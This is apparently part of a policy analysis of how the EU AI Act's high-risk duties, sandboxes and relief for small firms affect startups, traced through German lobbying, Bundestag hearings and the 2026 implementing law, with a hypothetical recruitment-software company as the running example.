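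Nobody can yet check these forecasts against actual costs. Under the deal negotiators reached in May 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone software such as the ranking tool, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that high-risk startups had raised more money on average than low-risk ones, so investors had not visibly marked them down by July 2024. Median funding was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million depending on the risk class, so compliance costs of €200,000 to €300,000 would use up about 8% to 21% of what a typical startup had raised.

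### What the KI Bundesverband wanted instead

The KI Bundesverband had already made the fixed-cost argument in March 2021, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In its nine-point plan, *Neun-Punkte-Plan zur Regulierung der KI in der EU* (2021), it asked lawmakers not to place any additional burden on small firms and startups. It cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which it said had harmed small advertising companies more than large ones and increased Google's and Facebook's market share.

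The association considered a general AI law unworkable because courts would have to decide which software counts as AI. It wanted the EU to update existing rules for cars, aircraft or medicine, and to regulate new uses only where the risk was high. It proposed eleven criteria for judging that risk, including whether a system handles personal data, whether it recommends or decides, and whether it affects people or only machines. The ranking software would rate as higher-risk on the first and third criteria, and as lower-risk on the second if a recruiter really reviews its suggestions.

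By July 2023 the German AI Association wanted Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, cut back to areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. It called the blanket inclusion of employment and education excessive. It also wanted duties to depend more on a provider's size, and opposed a second set of rules for products that other laws already cover. It welcomed the "significant risk" test that later became Article 6(3), but called Parliament's definition a tautology. It proposed asking instead whether the system is riskier than a person doing the same job.

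That test is harder to apply than it sounds. Biased hiring software can affect more applicants than a biased recruiter at one company, because it can repeat the same error at every company that buys it.

The association argued that far more systems would be high-risk than lawmakers intended, and cited the *AI Act Impact Survey*, to which it had contributed. A high share of high-risk systems shows that the Commission's cost forecast was too low, but it doesn't show that the list of high-risk uses is too long, because startups may be drawn to fields such as health and hiring, where mistakes do serious harm.

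### Overlapping laws

Some companies would have to pay for AI Act compliance on top of other regulatory costs. Liebl and Klein interviewed a healthcare startup that was developing software to warn intensive-care staff of rising brain pressure. Certification under the EU's medical device rules alone would cost it €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about a year. The founder could not estimate what the AI Act would add, and was thinking of giving up medical work for music and other creative uses.

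Later interviews support this. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They concluded that companies struggled most with how the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and finance, and that the Act itself is not the main obstacle. The bank N26 estimated that its existing risk-management rules already covered about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment.

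With an overlap of that size, a bank already has most of the necessary procedures in place, as the Commission assumed, but it may have to prove the same thing twice. Recruitment software has no comparable product approval regime, so the ranking company would face less duplication but have to build more from scratch.

Hacker and colleagues still found that the burden fell disproportionately on small firms. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health company Zana Technologies, said that a startup with a high-risk device must hire a regulatory officer as well as a technical chief "from day one". Even so, most participants welcomed the Act in principle.

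Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of problems companies face, but not how common those problems are. The study also has ties to the industry. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned it, the KI Bundesverband supported it, and Hacker and Kilian had both helped write the association's 2023 paper. Those ties make its main finding more credible, because a group close to the Act's critics had little reason to play down the Act's share of the burden.

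## Sandboxes, relief for small firms and the response in German politics

Startup groups mostly asked lawmakers to make it easier for small firms to comply with the AI Act, and they paid most attention to regulatory sandboxes.

### What Allied for Startups asked for

The day after the Commission published its proposal, Allied for Startups warned that European startups could be "saddled with a heavy regulatory load" and fall behind competitors elsewhere. Benedikt Blomeyer, its EU policy director, wanted the law to target high-risk applications and affect other companies as little as possible. He did not suggest sparing small companies that make high-risk systems.

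Two years later, Allied for Startups made more specific requests in *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023), a letter published on 12 June, two days before the European Parliament agreed its position. The group called for sandboxes that are free, easy to enter and governed by the same rules across the EU. Startups often move or change their product, and without common rules, a company that had prepared for a German sandbox might face different conditions in Spain.

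The letter also asked for a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would presume a high-risk system complied with the law if it met all the requirements when it left the sandbox. The ranking company would benefit a great deal, because it otherwise has only its own assessment to show customers. An inspector who later doubted the software would have to show what was wrong with it. But an authority could responsibly give this assurance only after examining the whole system, which takes many hours of expert work. A startup that rebuilds its product every few months would also soon be selling a version the authority had never examined.

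These were the umbrella group's demands. The Startup-Verband listed Allied for Startups among its memberships in 2024, but this does not prove that the Startup-Verband was a member in 2021 or 2023, and the letter has no named signatories.

### Lighter duties or an exemption

A lighter duty would still require the ranking company to check its data for bias but might let it record the result on a shorter form. A size exemption would let it sell the same software without any check because it has only ten employees. The KI Bundesverband's 2023 request that duties depend more on a provider's size falls between the two.

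The Startup-Verband does not appear to have asked for an exemption. Its deputy chair, Nicole Büttner-Thiel, the founder of the AI company Merantix Momentum, spoke for it at a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024. According to the verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), an MP asked her how the government could avoid overloading startups with bureaucracy. She answered that a startup's first five employees should not all be working on compliance, but that the startup's products must of course comply. The association's October 2025 statement on the German implementing law does not request an exemption either. Both sources date from after the negotiations, so they do not rule out an earlier request.

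The main argument against an exemption is that harm depends on how people use a system, whatever the size of the company that made it. In *EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz unter Einbeziehung von Wettbewerbsfähigkeit im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz*, Jürgen Geuter (2022) gave the example of a face recognition component, which can help a camera take better pictures or help a state watch its population. At the 2024 hearing, Oliver Suchy of the DGB, Germany's trade union federation, similarly distinguished image recognition on a production line from AI in a personnel department.

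If the ranking company had 200 customers that each received 500 applications a year, its ten employees would be responsible for software that scores 100,000 applications a year. Exempting the company would give those applicants less protection than people whose applications went through a large corporation's product. It would also give big employers a reason to buy from exempt suppliers.

Small companies tend to have fewer customers, so the average harm from exempting them might be modest. That supports a threshold based on the number of people affected rather than the number of staff. But under such a threshold, the duties would begin just as the product became successful, when redesigning it costs most.

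### German reactions, 2021–2023

The Bundesrat (2021), the states' chamber, adopted a resolution on the proposal on 17 September. It supported risk-based regulation but asked the federal government to prevent overregulation, protect SMEs from unreasonable burdens and seek further simplifications for them and startups. It warned that too many rules could discourage people with AI skills from founding companies or encourage them to leave Europe. It cited a study by the Commission and the European Investment Bank that put Europe's investment gap for AI startups and SMEs at €4 billion to €8 billion a year. The United States had about 2,500 such companies, while China and the EU had about 1,000 each.

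The Bundesrat particularly liked the sandboxes. It thought they could reduce legal uncertainty, which it called perhaps the greatest hurdle for SMEs, and it urged the government to start some quickly.

The states also wanted some rules to be stricter. They asked the government to consider more outside assessment of Annex III systems, and argued that it should be the norm where serious harm or violations of fundamental rights were possible. They wanted the high-risk list to include software that decides who gets health insurance or housing. Outside assessment would have meant extra fees and perhaps a long wait for the ranking company. The states knew delays were a risk, since they pointed to the shortage of testing bodies for medical devices. Much of the resolution matches startup lobbies' arguments, but it does not mention the Startup-Verband, and there is no evidence that the association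 influenced it.

Geuter, a technology critic, wrote his answers for a Bundestag hearing in September 2022. He doubted that companies in a highly competitive market would assess their own products reliably, and wanted outside checks. He expected the Act to restrict companies in high-risk fields somewhat and to have little effect on others. He did not believe strict rules would become a global selling point, because he thought the same hope had already failed with the GDPR.

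The committee also asked Geuter about a Bitkom survey in which 49% of companies called legal uncertainty an obstacle to using AI. He asked which uncertainties the companies meant. The question was fair, because a company unsure about data protection gains little from a clearer AI Act. He also criticised a compromise the Czech Council presidency had proposed in July 2022. By his reading, it removed systems from the high-risk class if a person made the final decision. He objected that employees rarely overrule software when doing so means extra work or puts their job at risk. Under such a rule, the ranking company could have escaped the duties by adding a button for recruiters to confirm each ranking.

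By November 2023 the debate had moved to foundation models, the large models that other companies build into their products. Germany, France and Italy proposed in a joint paper that the developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. This would have helped the few European startups that train such models, but offered little to the ranking company, whose duties come from the use of its software in recruitment. If the company built its product on someone else's model, it might even have been worse off, because it would have depended on what the developer chose to disclose.

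The Bundestag's digital committee put the joint initiative on its agenda for 13 December (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). By then, the EU's negotiators had reached their deal. In *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet*, Marvi and Zorn (2023) welcomed the deal on behalf of the Social Democrats (SPD), the chancellor's party. They praised the negotiators for dropping self-regulation, agreeing stricter rules for the most powerful models and not classing all generative AI as high-risk.

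Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, had taken the opposite view four days earlier. In the Bayerisches Digitalministerium's *Digitalminister Mehring warnt vor „Bürokratiefrust statt Innovationslust“* (2023), he called the planned law badly drafted and warned that documentation duties would leave European companies no air to breathe. He saw a particular danger in combining unclear risk classes with high fines for choosing the wrong one. He gave no figures and did not mention the relief for small firms.

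Mehring and the SPD did share a concern about who would enforce the Act in Germany. Mehring complained that nobody knew which authority would do it, while the SPD's Marvi and Zorn wanted one strong authority rather than responsibilities split among several. The Startup-Verband made the same request five months later.

### The hearing of May 2024

Büttner-Thiel told the committee that startups were there to compete and win, and that regulators were absolutely necessary. But she worried that companies would have to deal with several authorities that disagreed. If one handled data protection, another risk and a third market supervision, a startup could wait months while they settled their differences. She also feared a backlog like the one she had seen with digital health apps, when the responsible authority had too few qualified staff for the applications it received.

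She thought sandboxes could speed up approval and made two requests. The first was to admit a whole company to a sandbox so that it would not need fresh approval for each use of its technology. This would save time for young companies, which often change their ideas. But the adopted Act protects sandbox participants from fines, and admitting whole companies could extend that protection to products that the authority had not examined.

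She also wanted each authority to separate the staff who advise companies from those who check compliance. A founder will not speak openly about a product's weaknesses to someone only looking for mistakes. She named the United Kingdom as a place where this separation works well. She also asked for the AI vouchers for SMEs that the government's 2022 startup strategy had proposed.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, warned against expecting too much from sandboxes. They do not lower the Act's requirements, he said, though an authority may refrain from imposing fines. His warning carries some weight because he considered the Act unnecessary. He still urged Germany to start early and noted that Spain had begun work on a sandbox in June 2022. Ronja Kemmer of the Christian Democrats suspected that sandboxes were only a second-best solution, since companies should be able to innovate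 in the real world.

The experts for consumers, workers and civil society concentrated on the people whom AI systems affect:

- **Consumers.** Lina Ehrig of vzbv, the federation of consumer organisations, wanted a simple complaints procedure with one authority responsible from start to finish. She also asked for an independent advisory board.
- **Workers.** Suchy borrowed Büttner-Thiel's image and said that employees had to be on the pitch too. He wanted employers to assess the effects of AI on their staff and involve them before introducing it.
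- **Civil society.** Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, asked for a public register of all AI used by public bodies and a complete ban on biometric identification in public spaces.

Most of these requests concern authorities and organisations that use AI, so they would add little to a software startup's own costs. Suchy's proposal could still affect the ranking company indirectly, because its customers might take longer to buy.

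Startups and consumer advocates both wanted a central point of contact. Ehrig thought the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, was a logical choice. Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband also suggested it. Founders had told him that data protection authorities were more demanding in Berlin and Hamburg than in Munich, and he did not want AI supervision to vary in the same way. Büttner-Thiel declined to choose an authority and said only that supervision should be as centralized as possible.

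Kilian Groß of the European Commission reminded the committee that the Act applies directly and that member states may add rules only where it allows them to. Germany could therefore organise supervision and advice but could not exempt its startups from the duties of providers.

### What small firms received in the adopted Act

The adopted Act fulfils several of the demands, though not the presumption of conformity:

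| Demand | Adopted Act | Effect on the ranking company |
|---|---|---|
| Free sandboxes | Every country must provide access to at least one; SMEs pay nothing except for exceptional costs (Articles 57–58) | Can apply, with priority over larger firms |
| Uniform rules | The Commission sets common rules, and countries recognise each other's sandboxes (Article 58) | Participation in Germany also counts in Spain |
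| Presumption of conformity | None; authorities take the sandbox's final report "positively into account" (Article 57) | Still has to assess its own product |
| Less paperwork | Simplified technical documentation for SMEs (Article 11) | Benefits |
| Simpler quality management | Only for microenterprises (Article 63) | Just misses out |
| Lower assessment fees | Reduced for SMEs (Article 62) | No benefit, because it pays no such fee |
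| Lower fines | The lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover (Article 99) | Benefits greatly |

The largest change is to fines. Under the 2021 proposal, the ranking company could have been fined up to €30 million for poor training data. The adopted Act caps the fine for this breach at €15 million or 3% of turnover, and an SME pays at most the lower of the two. With revenue of €1 million, the company risks at most €30,000, a thousandth of the original figure. Authorities can still order a company to withdraw an unlawful product, which would be worse than the fine for a startup with only one product.

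The proposal limited the reduced fees to firms with fewer than 50 employees. The adopted Act extends them to all SMEs, which can have up to 249 employees.

Relief is weakest for quality management, which may be the largest cost. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, so the ranking company, with ten employees, does not qualify as one. Even a company with nine would have to meet the requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. This supports the startup groups' complaint that the relief did not match the burden.

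The evidence that Allied for Startups secured the free sandboxes is weak, because in its June 2023 letter the group endorsed provisions that Parliament's draft already contained. The group also acknowledged that the draft took more account of startups than the Commission's proposal had.

### The German implementing law and the Digital Omnibus

The Startup-Verband was largely satisfied with the government's draft implementing law in October 2025. It supported the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur and accepted that specialised authorities would remain responsible for sensitive fields such as finance, provided that they also helped companies to innovate. It welcomed the priority for startups and SMEs in advice and testing, and expected the planned AI service desk to be most useful to young companies without a legal department.

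Its main remaining request was for binding conformity checks inside the sandbox, which came close to the presumption that Allied for Startups wanted in 2023. Germany probably could not grant this in full on its own, because the Act determines the legal effect of a sandbox report.

The Bundestag debated the bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The next morning, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law had passed. The Bundesrat cleared it in July. The TÜV-Verband, which represents testing organisations, welcomed the central supervision but called for the authorities to build their capacity quickly (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-MIG*, 2026). Its members have a commercial interest in this because they hope to assess AI systems.

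The law took effect on 29 July 2026, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced the same day that it was taking on its central role immediately. According to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), the law covers the responsible authorities, support for innovation and fines. The EU's deadline for naming the authorities had been 2 August 2025, so German startups waited almost a year longer than planned for the single point of contact they had asked for. The association got the central authority it wanted, but the SPD, the KI Bundesverband and the testing organisations had wanted one too, and no source singles out the association's influence.

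The EU has since changed the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties and gives the ranking company 16 months beyond the original deadline of August 2026. A major reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. Kilian had told the Bundestag in May 2024 that companies would need the standards by autumn 2025 at the latest to have enough time to prepare, but the standards bodies did not finish them by then.

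In its omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission also sought to address the gap in quality management by opening the simplified procedures to all SMEs, including the ten-person company. It wanted to extend other relief, such as the lower fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees. That would help startups that outgrow SME status but reduce the smallest firms' advantage over mid-sized competitors.
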